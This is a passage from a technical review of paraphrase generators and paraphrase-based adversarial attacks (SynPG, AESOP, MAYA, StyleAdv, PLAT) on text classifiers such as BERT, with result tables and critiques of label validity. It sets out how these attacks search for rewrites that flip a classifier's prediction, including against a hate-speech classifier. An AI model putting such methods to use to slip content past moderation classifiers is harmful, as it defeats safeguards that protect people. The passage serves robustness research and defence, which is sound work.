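If the decoder gives the correct word a probability of 0.99, that word adds 0.01 to the loss, and at a probability of 0.5 it adds 0.69. A low loss is easy to reach for "He eats apples." because the parse has one slot each for a personal pronoun, a present-tense verb and a plural noun, and the bag has one word for each slot. Over millions of sentences, the decoder learns which words fit which slots, and it can then fill the slots of a parse from a different sentence.

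A network trained to reproduce a sentence can reach a low loss without using the parse if it reads the words in their original order. Huang and Chang trained such a network, and it copied its input. On pairs from ParaNMT-50M, its output matched the template of the reference paraphrase 33.5% of the time, compared with 33.6% for returning the original sentence unchanged. SCPN also reads the words in order, but it has to produce a different sentence from the one it receives, so copying would not give it a low loss.

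SynPG was trained on about 21 million sentences from ParaNMT-50M. These were the original English sentences from the better-scoring pairs, without their paraphrases.

### Different sentences with the same words and the same parse

"The nurse thanked the doctor" and "the doctor thanked the nurse" describe different events, but they contain the same words and have the same parse, so SynPG receives identical inputs for both. If both orders were equally common in the training text, a perfectly trained decoder would give "nurse" and "doctor" a probability of 0.5 each at the first noun. With three interchangeable nouns, only one of the six possible arrangements is right.

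Huang and Chang acknowledge that swapping subject and object changes the meaning, but reply that a decoder trained on a large corpus also learns which words usually fill which roles. The training text will contain many sentences in which dogs eat and few in which biscuits do, so given "dog", "biscuit" and "ate", the decoder will probably write "the dog ate the biscuit".

This works only if one order is much more plausible than the others. *Unsupervised Syntactically Controlled Paraphrase Generation with Abstract Meaning Representations*, which has the same first author as the SynPG paper, gives an example where both orders are plausible. Given a passive target structure, SynPG turned "The dog chased the cat on the street" into "The dog was chased by the cat on the street". In the paper's other example, plausibility should have been enough to determine the order, but SynPG turned "John will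 send a gift to Tom when Christmas comes" into "When Tom comes, John will send a gift to Christmas". This may have happened because SynPG decodes from left to right. "When Tom comes" is an ordinary way to start a sentence, and once the decoder had used "Tom" there, only "Christmas" was left as the recipient.

In sentiment classification, swapping two nouns often doesn't change the correct label. But "the film is funny, not sad" and "the film is sad, not funny" also have the same words and the same parse, and a classifier should label them differently. SynPG's similarity filter can't detect this swap because it uses the same word-averaging embedding model as SCPN's filter.

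The 2022 paper proposes a generator called AMRPG as a remedy. It replaces the bag of words with an abstract meaning representation (AMR), a graph of who does what to whom. AMRPG got the roles right in both examples. On ParaNMT-50M pairs, it also scored 39.1 on BLEU, compared with 32.2 for SynPG. BLEU measures, on a scale from 0 to 100, how many short word sequences a text shares with a reference. Like SynPG, AMRPG needs no paraphrase pairs, but it does need a program that turns sentences into AMR graphs.

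### Word dropout

Early versions of SynPG rarely used words that weren't in the input, because the network was trained only to put given words in order. Huang and Chang therefore randomly remove words from the bag during training, each with a probability of 0.4. The decoder is still trained to produce the complete sentence, so it has to supply the missing words from context. A ten-word sentence keeps all of its words less than 1% of the time. This dropout probably explains how SynPG could turn "these children are gonna die if we don't act now" into "if we don't act now, these children will die", replacing "are gonna" with "will".

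Raising the dropout rate made the output match the target structure more often, because the decoder had more freedom in its choice of words, but it also made SynPG worse at keeping the meaning. BLEU peaked at a rate of 0.4 on three of the four test sets, all but ParaNMT-50M, and Huang and Chang recommend that value. A higher rate would give an attacker more varied candidates and more invalid flips, though Huang and Chang did not measure either effect.

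### From a template to a paraphrase

SynPG, like SCPN, needs a full target parse, so a second network with the same architecture as SynPG expands templates into full parses. Its input is part-of-speech tags instead of words. For "He eats apples." it receives the unordered tags for a pronoun, a present-tense verb, a plural noun and a full stop, plus the template (S(NP)(VP)(.)), and learns to produce the full parse. It too can learn from single sentences. Unlike SCPN's parse generator, it doesn't receive the original sentence's full parse, which shows how the words group into phrases, but the number of tags indicates how long the sentence should be.

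Huang and Chang filter out nonsensical results as Iyyer and colleagues did. They keep the minimum similarity score of 0.7 but lower the minimum n-gram overlap from 0.5 to 0.3. They do not explain the change, but the stricter limit would probably have removed many sound paraphrases, because moving clauses around breaks up word sequences and dropout brings in new words. The looser limit lets in more of these paraphrases, but also more sentences that have lost part of the original.

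With different templates, SynPG turned "she doesn't keep pictures from her childhood" into "perhaps she doesn't keep pictures from her childhood" and "why doesn't she keep her pictures from childhood". Huang and Chang consider most such outputs grammatical and similar in meaning to the original. These two changes would be harmless in a test of sentiment. But the first output no longer asserts that she doesn't keep the pictures, and the second presupposes it. When the task is to decide whether one sentence follows from another, either change could alter the correct label.

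### More control, less grammar

Huang and Chang tested how often the output's template exactly matches that of a reference paraphrase. They used ParaNMT-50M, question pairs from Quora, news sentences from MRPC, and paraphrases from PAN. The figures are percentages.

| Method | ParaNMT-50M | Quora | PAN | MRPC |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original returned unchanged | 33.6 | 55.0 | 37.3 | 47.9 |
| SynPG, template only | 54.1 | 73.4 | 51.7 | 62.3 |
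| SynPG, full parse | 71.0 | 82.6 | 66.3 | 74.0 |
| SCPN, full parse | 83.9 | 87.1 | 72.3 | 80.1 |

The row for SynPG with templates is the most relevant to an attack, because an attacker has no reference paraphrase to parse. As with SCPN, most of the loss in that row comes from the step that turns the generated parse into a sentence, since 98.4% of the parses generated for ParaNMT-50M had the right template. The 54.1% is close to the 51.6% that Iyyer and colleagues measured for SCPN with templates, though on a different sample.

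Crowd workers also rated 100 filtered paraphrases each from SynPG, back-translation through German, and SIVAE, with three workers rating every sentence. Like SynPG, SIVAE receives a parse, but it does not separate the parse from the words and mostly copies its input. The last column gives the "hit rate", the share of outputs that are grammatical paraphrases and have the target structure.

| Generator | Grammatical paraphrase | Ungrammatical paraphrase | Not a paraphrase | Hit rate |
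|---|---|---|---|---|
| SynPG | 44.3% | 32.0% | 23.7% | 28.9% |
| SIVAE | 57.6% | 20.3% | 22.0% | 6.5% |
| Back-translation | 63.6% | 22.4% | 14.0% | 11.0% |

SynPG's hit rate is more than twice that of back-translation. About 65% of its grammatical paraphrases had the target structure, compared with 17% for back-translation, which receives no target and matches only by chance. But more than half of SynPG's output was ungrammatical or not a paraphrase. The first column shows that it did 19 points worse than back-translation on this measure, a gap too large to be chance. Huang and Chang explain that a system that stays close to its input keeps the input's grammar, while SynPG has to build a new sentence.

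An attacker would probably do worse than these ratings suggest. The target structures came from real paraphrases of the same sentences, so they were bound to fit, while a template from a fixed list may not. The paper concludes that SynPG's quality is competitive with that of supervised systems (those trained on paraphrase pairs), but the crowd workers did not rate any supervised systems. The claim is based on BLEU scores, where SynPG's result depends on extra training text. On the news pairs, the basic SynPG scored 26.2, below the 30.7 for returning the original unchanged. Adding 24 million sentences from another corpus raised this to 36.2, and further training on one sentence from each test pair raised it to 44.6, above SCPN's 41.8. An attacker with unlabelled film reviews could adapt the generator to them in the same way.

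### Had SCPN seen the test pairs?

SCPN's lead over SynPG in template match is 12.9 points on ParaNMT-50M but only 4.5 to 6.1 points on the other three sets. One possible reason is that SCPN had already trained on the ParaNMT-50M test pairs. Huang and Chang sampled 6,400 pairs from the corpus and ran the trained model that Iyyer and colleagues had released. They do not say that they left out pairs from SCPN's training data, and that data came from the same corpus. (They do not say so for SynPG either, but SynPG can have seen only one half of each pair.)

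The 83.9% looks suspicious next to the 64.5% match that Iyyer and colleagues reported in SCPN's own paper, measured on pairs held out from training and with the true parse of the reference as input. SCPN's BLEU score was also higher on ParaNMT-50M, at 58.3, than elsewhere, where it ranged from 37.6 to 41.8. SynPG scored about as well on Quora as on ParaNMT-50M.

Neither comparison proves an overlap. SCPN reached 72.3% on PAN, which was not in its training data, so it can beat 64.5% on unfamiliar sentences. The two papers may have used different parsers for scoring, and Huang and Chang limited sentences to 40 words. SCPN learned to imitate machine-translated English, and the reference paraphrases in ParaNMT-50M are machine translations, so its BLEU there would be higher even on new pairs. An overlap is still likely, so the smaller gaps on the other test sets are the safer estimate of how much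 SynPG loses by training without paraphrase pairs.

### Retraining classifiers on SynPG's paraphrases

Huang and Chang use SynPG to defend classifiers. Their defence is similar to the one in the SCPN paper, with SynPG supplying four extra paraphrases for each training example. They then test it by attacking with SCPN, using five candidates per test example. Later authors, including Moraffah and Liu, used SynPG as an attack baseline.

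The three tasks were SST-2, a version of the film-review task; MRPC, now used to test whether two sentences mean the same thing; and RTE, which tests whether one text follows from another. The table has two rows for each task because the 2022 paper on AMRPG repeated the experiment.

| Task | Experiment | Broken before | Broken after | Accuracy before | Accuracy after |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SST-2 | 2021 | 46.7% | 39.6% | 91.9% | 88.9% |
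| SST-2 | 2022 | 38.8% | 38.5% | 92.2% | 91.5% |
| MRPC | 2021 | 52.8% | 35.5% | 84.1% | 80.1% |
| MRPC | 2022 | 52.9% | 42.2% | 83.3% | 80.6% |
| RTE | 2021 | 58.3% | 33.9% | 63.2% | 60.7% |
| RTE | 2022 | 58.1% | 40.3% | 62.1% | 61.7% |

In the 2021 experiment, retraining reduced the share of broken examples by between 7 and 24 points across the three tasks, but it also reduced accuracy on unaltered text by 3.0 points on SST-2, 4.0 on MRPC and 2.5 on RTE. Whether retraining is worthwhile depends on how often attacks occur. It is unclear from the paper whether the broken shares are percentages of the examples that each classifier had labelled correctly. If so, accuracy under attack rises from about 49% to 54% on SST-2, from 40% to 52% on MRPC and from 26% to 40% on RTE. Retraining then gives more correct answers overall only if attacks make up more than about 39% of inputs on SST-2, 25%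 on MRPC and 15% on RTE.

The loss of accuracy may come from faulty labels. If about a quarter of SynPG's outputs are not paraphrases, some of the new training examples have labels that no longer fit. That would matter more for MRPC and RTE, where the label depends on exact meaning, than for sentiment.

In the repeat, the benefit held on MRPC and RTE but was smaller, and on SST-2 it almost vanished. AMRPG's paraphrases did slightly better than SynPG's in the same experiment, with 36.7%, 38.3% and 39.3% broken on SST-2, MRPC and RTE. On RTE they also lowered accuracy more, to 58.8%. A classifier that answers a yes-or-no question correctly only 62% of the time is already unsure of many examples, so the RTE figures may partly reflect answers that any rewording would have changed.

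Sun, Ma and Peng (2021) report in *AESOP* that the templates supplied with SynPG are a subset of SCPN's. The retrained classifiers had therefore been trained on some of the templates that the attack used, and as with SCPN's own defence, the gains may not extend to other templates. Huang and Chang also did not have people check the label flips.

### Fixed templates in a later unsupervised generator

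SynPG still needs someone to choose the templates, which Huang and Chang name as a limitation. The AMRPG paper adds that how to score structures and reject those that don't suit a sentence remains an open question. Several later projects improved on SynPG, but not all of them addressed template choice.

*Syntactically-Informed Unsupervised Paraphrasing with Non-Parallel Data* (Yang, Liu and colleagues, 2021) presents SUP, a generator that also learns without pairs. SUP reads the words in order and prevents copying by a different method, a variational autoencoder. This network compresses each sentence into a list of numbers and adds random noise to it, so the decoder cannot recover everything from the list and has to use the template. In a further round of training, SUP rewrites a sentence to fit a different template, and the loss penalises results that miss that template. Because this penalty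 alone improved the match at the expense of meaning, the loss also penalises results from which SUP cannot reconstruct the original.

The strength of the compression has much the same effect as SynPG's dropout rate. When Yang and colleagues raised the compression weight from 0.1 to 1.5, the template match on Quora questions rose from 70.8% to 80.7%, while the similarity score to the reference fell from 0.750 to 0.673. Of 100 outputs rated at an intermediate setting, 35% were grammatical paraphrases, 30% were ungrammatical and 35% were not paraphrases.

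In the attack, SUP uses the ten most frequent templates for every sentence, so it has the same limitation as SynPG. Yang and colleagues adapted SUP to film reviews and then used it to attack an LSTM classifier of those reviews, requiring an overlap of at least 0.5 with the original. The table compares SUP with SCPN in the same test.

| Generator | Broken | Validity | Broken after retraining |
|---|---|---|---|
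| SUP | 28.0% | 68.0% | 25.0% |
| SCPN | 29.2% | 72.2% | 21.3% |

SUP broke nearly as many reviews as SCPN without training on paraphrase pairs, but retraining on its paraphrases helped less. Test accuracy fell from 84.6% to 83.3% after retraining with either generator's paraphrases. SCPN broke 29.2% of reviews, well below the 41.8% in its original paper, although the dataset and classifier design were the same. The choice of templates and the filter details can evidently matter more than which of the two generators is used.

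SUP changes the structure but rarely the vocabulary, which Yang and colleagues attribute to the lack of paraphrase pairs. One of its successful attacks preserves the meaning, rewriting "though only 60 minutes long, the film is packed with information and impressions" as "the film is only 60 minutes long and packed with information and impressions". Another changes the criticism, turning a film "thirsty for reflection, itself taking on adolescent qualities" into one "thirsty for taking on adolescent qualities".

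### AESOP: retrieving a structure that suits the sentence

AESOP does choose its own target structures. It looks up how people or translation programs have rephrased sentences of a similar form. First it reduces the parse of the original to its top levels and compares the result, as a string of brackets, with the reduced parses of all source sentences in its training pairs. It keeps the m most similar. For each of these it then draws target structures at random, with the probability

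P(target | source) = (number of pairs with this source and target structure) / (number of pairs with this source structure).

Common changes of form therefore come up often, but rare ones can still come up. With one structure, "all this gold's gonna make things different" became "because of the gold, everything will change", and with another it became "with the gold everything changes".

The method counts paraphrase pairs, so AESOP gives up SynPG's advantage of not needing them. AESOP also starts from BART, a language model already trained on large amounts of text, which helps with fluency. To separate the two effects, Sun and colleagues also ran AESOP with SCPN's ten fixed templates. Graduate students judged ten paraphrases of each of 50 sentences and accepted only those that were natural, fluent and true to the original. The table shows the share they accepted.

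| Generator and templates | Quora questions | ParaNMT-50M sentences |
|---|---|---|
| SCPN, ten fixed templates | 33.0% | 17.4% |
| AESOP, the same ten templates | 58.0% | 49.0% |
| AESOP, retrieved structures | 65.0% | 70.6% |

Most of the improvement comes from the better generator. Retrieval adds 7 points on the questions and almost 22 on the more varied sentences from ParaNMT-50M. Quality also depends on the structure's rank. The judges accepted 100% and 90% of the paraphrases made from the top-ranked structure, so an attack that tries all ten structures moves from nearly certain paraphrases to doubtful ones.

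AESOP's output is fluent partly because it does not always follow the template. Given "i had a dream yesterday and it was about you" and a template that opens with an adverb, SCPN produced "maybe it was about you". AESOP produced "you were in my dream last night", which keeps the meaning but does not match the template. An attacker gets a sound candidate this way but loses some control over its form. AESOP was still competitive in 2023, when *Evaluating Large Language Models on Controlled Generation Tasks* found that it beat ChatGPT prompted with five worked examples, both in keeping the meaning and in matching the target structure.

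Sun and colleagues attacked BERT classifiers for SST-2 and RTE with the five best of ten paraphrases per example. They collected the paraphrases that flipped the classifier's prediction and had three crowd workers relabel each one, which gave 404 new test sentences for SST-2 and 341 examples for RTE. BERT's accuracy against the new labels was 18.6% on SST-2 and 46.9% on RTE.

BERT had given every collected paraphrase a different label from the original's. Where the crowd workers agreed with BERT, either the paraphrase had changed the correct label or the original label was doubtful. This happened with nearly half of the flips on RTE and fewer than a fifth on SST-2, though SST-2 workers could also answer "undecided", so validity there may be lower than 81%. AESOP's paraphrases were better than SCPN's by every rating above, but a large share of its flips on RTE, which depends on exact meaning,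 were still invalid.

They then retrained BERT with five paraphrases per training example from each generator and tested it on the relabelled flips.

| Paraphrases used | SST-2, original set | SST-2, flips | RTE, original set | RTE, flips |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 91.9% | 18.6% | 62.8% | 46.9% |
| SCPN | 89.7% | 46.5% | 68.6% | 49.6% |
| SynPG | 85.3% | 47.0% | 61.7% | 49.0% |
| AESOP | 91.1% | 48.5% | 62.5% | 58.4% |

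On SST-2, all three generators helped about equally against the flips, but SynPG lowered accuracy on ordinary text by 6.6 points and AESOP by 0.8. On RTE, only AESOP made a clear difference, but it had an advantage because it had generated the flips. Some of the improvement on SST-2 might also have appeared without any paraphrases, because the test set consists of sentences that one classifier got wrong, and a second classifier trained on the same data without paraphrases would probably not repeat every mistake. Sun and colleagues do not report results for such a classifier.

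### ParaAMR: varying the structure through the meaning

*ParaAMR* (Huang, Iyer and colleagues, 2023) approaches the problem through the training data, a collection of about 15.5 million sentences with almost seven paraphrases for each. A program turns every sentence into an AMR graph, whose root is the main point of the sentence, usually its main verb. It then picks another node at random, makes it the new root and reverses the arrows where necessary. A second program writes a sentence from the altered graph, which tends to begin with the new root. The method uses no template and keeps the connections between the concepts the same.

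ParaAMR's method turned "I know for them to approve this price, they'll need statistical documentation" into "They need statistical documentation to approve these prices, I know". ParaNMT-50M's paraphrase changes "price" to "award", apparently because of a mix-up between "price" and "prize" in the Czech translation. Some nodes make poor starting points, so Huang and colleagues discard sentences with a perplexity above 120. Turning the top three levels of an original's parse into those of its paraphrase takes an average of 5.86 edits in ParaAMR and 3.28 in ParaNMT-50M, by an automatic count. ParaAMR's similarity score is slightly lower, at 82.05 against 84.28. Crowd workers found important information changed or missing in 26.3% of ParaAMR's paraphrases and 24.6% of ParaNMT-50M's, a difference too small to mean much in samples of 300.

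Huang and colleagues did not test robustness to attacks. Their nearest experiment trains classifiers on only 15 or 30 examples plus three paraphrases of each. Training the paraphrase generator on ParaAMR gave the best accuracy of the four collections in five out of six cases, but on RTE with 15 examples, accuracy was lower than with no paraphrases added (53.0% against 54.1%). For these paraphrases they returned to fixed templates, using the same three for every sentence: a full statement, a bare verb phrase and a bare noun phrase.

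## MAYA and StyleAdv: rewriting phrases and rewriting style

Template attacks produce few candidates for each sentence, and most keep its vocabulary and register. Two attacks from 2021 enlarge the search space. MAYA rewrites phrases inside a sentence and can combine several rewrites, while StyleAdv rewrites the whole sentence in another style, such as that of a tweet or the Bible.

### How MAYA searches

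Chen, Su and Wei (2021), in *Multi-granularity Textual Adversarial Attack with Behavior Cloning*, describe MAYA as a loop of three steps:

1. **Generate.** A parser finds the constituents of the sentence, which are the phrases and clauses in its parse tree, up to the whole sentence. Three programs paraphrase each constituent and leave the rest of the sentence alone. One back-translates, one is a paraphraser built on the language model T5, and one is STRAP, the style-transfer system behind StyleAdv. MAYA rejects rewrites with more grammatical errors than the original, as counted by LanguageTool, and prefers the rewrite whose embedding is closest to the original's. It also makes one version of the sentence for each word, with that word blanked out.
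2. **Verify.** MAYA submits all these versions to the victim classifier. If any paraphrased version flips the label, the attack returns the one most similar to the original.
3. **Pick.** Otherwise, MAYA keeps the version that most reduces the classifier's confidence in the correct label and starts again from there. If that version contains a blank, BERT first suggests ten words for it, a dictionary check removes antonyms, and MAYA tries the rest in turn.

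MAYA can keep a damaging rewrite of one phrase and then change another, whereas an attack that ranks whole-sentence paraphrases stops after choosing the best one.

The sentence "The young cast gives a lovely performance" shows how the candidates multiply. Its parse has four constituents longer than a word: the whole sentence, the subject ("the young cast"), the verb phrase ("gives a lovely performance") and the object ("a lovely performance"). If each of the three programs rewrites each constituent once, there are 12 candidates, barely more than ten templates give. Combining the rewrites gives more. The subject has four versions, counting the original, and the verb phrase has seven: the original, three with a new object, and three rewritten as a whole. That makes 4 × 7 − 1 = 27 altered sentences, plus three rewrites of the full sentence, or 30 in all. Ten substitutes for each of the seven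 words add another 70, before any combinations. MAYA tests only a small part of these possibilities because it carries a single candidate from each round to the next.

The advantage grows with the length of the text. If every phrase in a parse tree splits into two parts, a text of n words has n − 1 constituents longer than one word. An average item in AG's News, a collection of short news reports, has about 39 words, so it could have up to 38 such constituents, while ten templates still give ten candidates.

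In one sports report, MAYA changed only the end of a long sentence, from "when they welcome the Wolf Pack to Allen Fieldhouse" to "when the Wolf Pack is welcomed to the semifinals". All the other attacks that Chen and colleagues tried failed on this text. The semifinal is not in the original, but the topic is still sport. A template attack would have had to rewrite the whole sentence to change that clause.

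### Where MAYA's flips come from

Chen and colleagues attacked an LSTM, BERT and RoBERTa on three tasks: sentiment (SST-2), news topics (AG's News) and inference (MNLI), where the classifier decides whether one sentence follows from another, contradicts it or does neither. The table shows the results against BERT. BERT-Attack is a word-substitution attack, and MAYAπ is a version of MAYA that learns to choose candidates itself. The last column gives the change in the number of grammatical errors.

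| Task | Attack | Success rate | Queries per success | Perplexity | Grammatical errors |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SST-2 | BERT-Attack | 90.4% | 81 | 687 | +15.3% |
| SST-2 | MAYA | 98.8% | 71 | 415 | −4.2% |
| SST-2 | MAYAπ | 94.4% | 18 | 436 | −4.1% |
| MNLI | BERT-Attack | 82.1% | 115 | 11,762 | +16.1% |
| MNLI | MAYA | 91.7% | 76 | 599 | −2.0% |
| MNLI | MAYAπ | 85.4% | 27 | 719 | +2.5% |
| AG's News | BERT-Attack | 81.3% | 181 | 375 | +9.5% |
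| AG's News | MAYA | 93.1% | 203 | 207 | −15.0% |
| AG's News | MAYAπ | 81.0% | 42 | 236 | −17.5% |

Most of MAYA's success comes from replacing single words. When Chen and colleagues restricted it to phrases and clauses, it succeeded on 51.9% of the SST-2 sentences, and when they restricted it to whole sentences and clauses, it succeeded on 12.9%. BERT-Attack, which changes only words, reached 90.4%. Chen and colleagues also found that about two thirds of the units MAYA selected on SST-2 were single words or punctuation marks. Phrase rewriting therefore adds about eight points to the success rate of word substitution, though it also makes the text more fluent.

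The 12.9% understates what whole-sentence paraphrases can do, because MAYA's filters favour cautious rewrites. Without those filters, SCPN broke 52.7% in the same paper. The low figure matters for later comparisons because Moraffah and Liu use a whole-sentence-only version of MAYA, which lacks most of the original attack's strength.

Chen and colleagues asked three annotators to label the sentiment of 100 original SST-2 sentences mixed with 100 adversarial ones. The annotators agreed with the official label on 88% of the originals and 84% of the adversarial sentences. They rated the originals 4.24 out of 5 for naturalness and the adversarial sentences 3.96. The 84% is roughly comparable to the 77.1% validity that Iyyer and colleagues found for SCPN, because in both cases people chose a label without seeing the original. Both figures have the weakness that lucky guesses count as agreement.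 The attack also mostly swaps words, so we can infer little from the 84% about the validity of the phrase rewrites.

### Learning to choose without asking

MAYA submits every candidate to the classifier in every round. MAYAπ, a BERT model, avoids most of these queries by predicting which candidate MAYA would choose. It reads the original together with one candidate and scores the candidate. In each round, the attack submits the highest-scoring candidate. It needs extra queries only when that candidate contains a blank and it has to try out words to fill it.

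Chen and colleagues train MAYAπ by behaviour cloning, which means it learns to imitate an expert's decisions, in this case MAYA's. They first train a local classifier with the same architecture as the victim. MAYA then attacks this classifier, and MAYAπ learns to give the highest score to whichever candidate MAYA picks. During training, each round starts from MAYAπ's own previous choice, even when MAYA would have chosen differently, so MAYAπ also learns what to do after its own mistakes.

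On SST-2, MAYAπ needed 18 queries, compared with 72 for the version of MAYA it was trained to imitate, which uses only back-translation. Its success rate was 94.4%, down from 97.8%. An untrained MAYAπ, which chooses more or less at random, still succeeded on 74.2% of the sentences with 31 queries. Flips are evidently so common in the search space that even poor choices often lead to one. The local model used for training also doesn't need to have the same architecture as the victim. MAYAπ succeeded against RoBERTa 94.9% of the time after training against a local BERT, and 95.2% after training against a local RoBERTa. The query counts exclude the attack's use of the local classifier, which requires labelled training data for the task.

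Chen and colleagues also adapted MAYAπ to classifiers that return only a label. When none of the candidate words for a blank flips the label, the classifier's output doesn't show which came closest. The attack therefore keeps the sentence *least* similar to the original, on the theory that it is nearest to a flip. This version has a success rate of 94.9% on SST-2, but its rule pushes the search away from the original meaning. The human check covered only the main version of MAYA.

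An attack that relies on the classifier's scores is also vulnerable to noise in them. *Fooling the Textual Fooler via Randomizing Latent Representations* (2023) tests a defence, AdvFooler, that randomises the classifier's internal representation of a text. In one example, this made MAYA choose the last paraphrase on its list instead of the first, although the last was not the most damaging.

### STRAP: into neutral wording and out again

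StyleAdv gets its candidates from STRAP (Style Transfer via Paraphrasing), which was designed to change the style of a sentence without changing its meaning. *Reformulating Unsupervised Style Transfer as Paraphrase Generation* (Krishna, Wieting and Iyyer, 2020) introduced STRAP and uses "style" to mean patterns in word choice and sentence structure, as distinct from content. A lot of earlier work had treated sentiment as a style and turned positive reviews into negative ones. Such a generator would be useless for attacking a sentiment classifier, because every successful rewrite would also change the correct label.

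STRAP works in two steps. Let f be a model that paraphrases any sentence into neutral wording, and g_j a model that rewrites neutral text in style j. For an original s, the output is

s′ = g_j(f(s)).

Few collections pair the same sentences in different styles, so Krishna and colleagues make their own pairs. They take many sentences in style j, run each sentence x through f to get a neutral version z, and train g_j to recover x from z. For example, if f turns "Wherefore weepest thou?" into "Why are you crying?", the Shakespeare model learns to turn the second back into the first. The same model can then be applied to the neutral version of a film review. Both f and g_j are versions of the language model GPT-2. Adding a new style requires only a collection of text in that style.

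The method works only if f removes most of the original style, so Krishna and colleagues train f on pairs from ParaNMT-50M that differ a lot. They discard pairs that share more than half of their words or three-word sequences, pairs that keep their shared words in much the same order, and pairs with a similarity score below 0.7. Only about 75,000 of the 50 million pairs remain. STRAP therefore learns from the kind of free rewriting that the overlap filter in the SCPN attack discards.

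On a test that converts between formal and informal English, STRAP scored 45.5 on a combined measure of style, similarity and fluency, well above the 20.0 and 18.6 of two earlier systems but far below the 83.8 of human-written references. People had judged fewer than a quarter of the earlier systems' outputs to be paraphrases. In an attack, STRAP rewrites a sentence into neutral wording and then into another style, and either step can lose something from the original.

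### StyleAdv: up to fifty rewrites in five styles

*Mind the Style of Text!* (Qi, Chen and colleagues, 2021) uses five of STRAP's styles: Shakespeare, tweets, the Bible, Romantic poetry and song lyrics. Changing STRAP's random seed can produce different outputs in the same style. Qi and colleagues allow 50 queries per original, enough for ten outputs in each style. The attacker sees only the predicted label. If several candidates flip it, StyleAdv keeps the one whose Sentence-BERT embedding is closest to the original's. An attacker who generates all 50 before choosing tends to find a closer match than one who stops at the first batch with a flip, but uses more queries.

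The experiments used SST-2, AG's News and HateSpeech, a set of posts that a classifier labels as hateful or clean. This table compares StyleAdv with SCPN as attacks on BERT. The grammar columns give the number of errors LanguageTool found.

| Task | Success, SCPN | Success, StyleAdv | Perplexity, SCPN | Perplexity, StyleAdv | Errors, SCPN | Errors, StyleAdv |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SST-2 | 52.8% | 91.5% | 553 | 229 | 3.20 | 1.15 |
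| HateSpeech | 6.6% | 51.3% | 223 | 263 | 3.37 | 1.26 |
| AG's News | 33.0% | 58.4% | 344 | 339 | 4.51 | 3.14 |

StyleAdv succeeded on 96% of the SST-2 sentences against two smaller relatives of BERT, and on 81% of the news items against one and 90% against the other. It produced fewer errors than SCPN in every test, although SCPN's few flips on HateSpeech had lower perplexity when the target was BERT.

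The number of attempts may explain part of the gap in success rates. Qi and colleagues ran SCPN with its default settings. If that meant ten templates, StyleAdv had up to five times as many candidates. If candidates were independent and equally good, an attack that succeeds 52.8% of the time with ten would succeed about 98% of the time with fifty, more often than StyleAdv did. Overlap between candidates and uneven difficulty would lower that figure, but the results still don't show that a change of style is more likely to flip a label than a change of syntax.

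Both attacks did worst on hate speech. Qi and colleagues suspect that the classifier relies mainly on a few abusive words, which are hard to replace by paraphrasing. If so, the weakness would affect paraphrase attacks in general, but they leave the question to future work.

StyleAdv's human check was less favourable than MAYA's. Three annotators judged whether each of 200 adversarial examples from SST-2 kept its original's sentiment. By majority vote, 49.5% did, compared with 43% for SCPN and 3% for an attack that alters sentence embeddings with a generative adversarial network. With samples of 200, chance could explain the difference between StyleAdv and SCPN. If the 49.5% holds for the attack on BERT, StyleAdv returned a valid flip for about 45% of the originals, roughly half its reported success rate.

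SCPN's 43% is far below the 77.1% in its own paper. The victim models were stronger this time, which tends to raise the share of invalid flips, and the annotators compared sentiments instead of choosing a label. The SCPN version used here may also have lacked the original filters.

### What comes along with a style

STRAP can produce "know not of" for "unfamiliar with", or the clipped phrasing of a tweet, which no template specifies. But text in a given style also has typical subjects and a typical tone, and g_j learns these together with the grammar. In the Bible style, a reviewer's description of a film as "a stunning lyrical work of considerable force and truth" became "a mighty work of the lord, with a mighty work of power and truth". The rewrite is still praise, but it drops "lyrical" and adds a reference to God.

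Qi and colleagues print one complete example, a positive review that calls a film an eye-opener for anyone unfamiliar with Pentecostal practices and "hell houses". STRAP rewrote it in five styles, and only the tweet version flipped the classifier's label. That version, which begins "This eye-opener is for anyone who has no idea about", is fluent and still roughly positive. The other four all say "great eye-opener", although "great" is not in the original, so STRAP strengthened the praise in every version except the one that fooled the classifier. None of the five mentions the houses. Most refer instead to "the theatrical phenomenon of hell", which changes the subject but hardly affects the sentiment.

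Changes of this kind could just as easily weaken or reverse a sentence's sentiment. *Rethink the Evaluation for Attack Strength of Backdoor Attacks* (2022) suggests that uncontrolled style transfer may also change the correct labels in attacks that plant restyled sentences in a classifier's training data. The method can't work at all when the style is itself the label, as in telling Modern from Early Modern English.

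*A Survey of Text Style Transfer* (2024) mentions a later attack that uses style transfer to expand the search space of an optimisation algorithm.

### Broken joins and lost labels

MAYA's main risk is that a rewritten phrase may not fit the words around it, because its paraphrase programs receive only the phrase. Lei, Cao and colleagues (2022), in *Phrase-level Textual Adversarial Attack with Label Preservation*, give several examples. In a restaurant review, MAYA changed a complaint that the quality of the food "has really plummeted over the past year" to "has really last year was a big one for the fall". In a report on a swimming final, the program apparently received a verb phrase and returned a full sentence, which produced "Michael Phelps the gold medal in the 400 individual medley was won by him".

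They also object that MAYA loses the label. In one positive review, it changed "I love this place" to "I know this place". In another, "excellent food" became "the food", and "fresh" portions became "expensive" ones. A similarity score doesn't reliably catch such changes, because most of the review is unchanged and the new words fit the same context.

Their alternative, PLAT, also starts from a parse but replaces phrases in a different way:

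1. It masks each phrase a in turn and measures its importance, I(a) = P(y | x) − P(y | x without a), where P is the probability that the victim classifier gives to the correct label y. It then attacks the phrases in order of importance.
2. It puts a blank in place of the phrase and has BART, a language model trained to restore missing text, fill the blank up to 5,000 times. BART sees the text on both sides, so the new phrase usually fits.
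3. It removes fillings that suit another label better than the correct one.
4. It keeps the filling that most reduces P(y | x). If the label has not flipped, it moves on to the next phrase, up to a maximum of eleven.

The third step is the label-preservation filter. Lei and colleagues fine-tune a language model to estimate how likely a phrase is in texts of each class. If L(b, y) is the likelihood of the new phrase b in its context for a text with label y, the filter requires

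R = L(b, y) / max L(b, y′) ≥ 1,

where the maximum is over all the other labels y′. "Hate" in "I hate this place" should fail because it is more likely in a negative review. The filter amounts to a second classifier, and a flip has to fool the first without changing the verdict of the second. It will therefore also reject some sound rewrites, such as praise worded in a way that is more common in complaints.

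The table compares the attacks against BERT on Yelp restaurant reviews and AG's News. "New errors" is the average number of grammatical errors that the attack added to a text.

| Attack | Yelp: success | Yelp: perplexity | Yelp: new errors | AG's News: success | AG's News: perplexity | AG's News: new errors |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| PLAT | 98.4% | 56.8 | 0.33 | 95.7% | 80.3 | 0.58 |
| MAYA | 97.0% | 78.9 | 5.23 | 94.2% | 168.6 | 4.30 |
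| StyleAdv | 90.1% | 132.0 | −0.64 | 79.6% | 111.3 | −0.31 |

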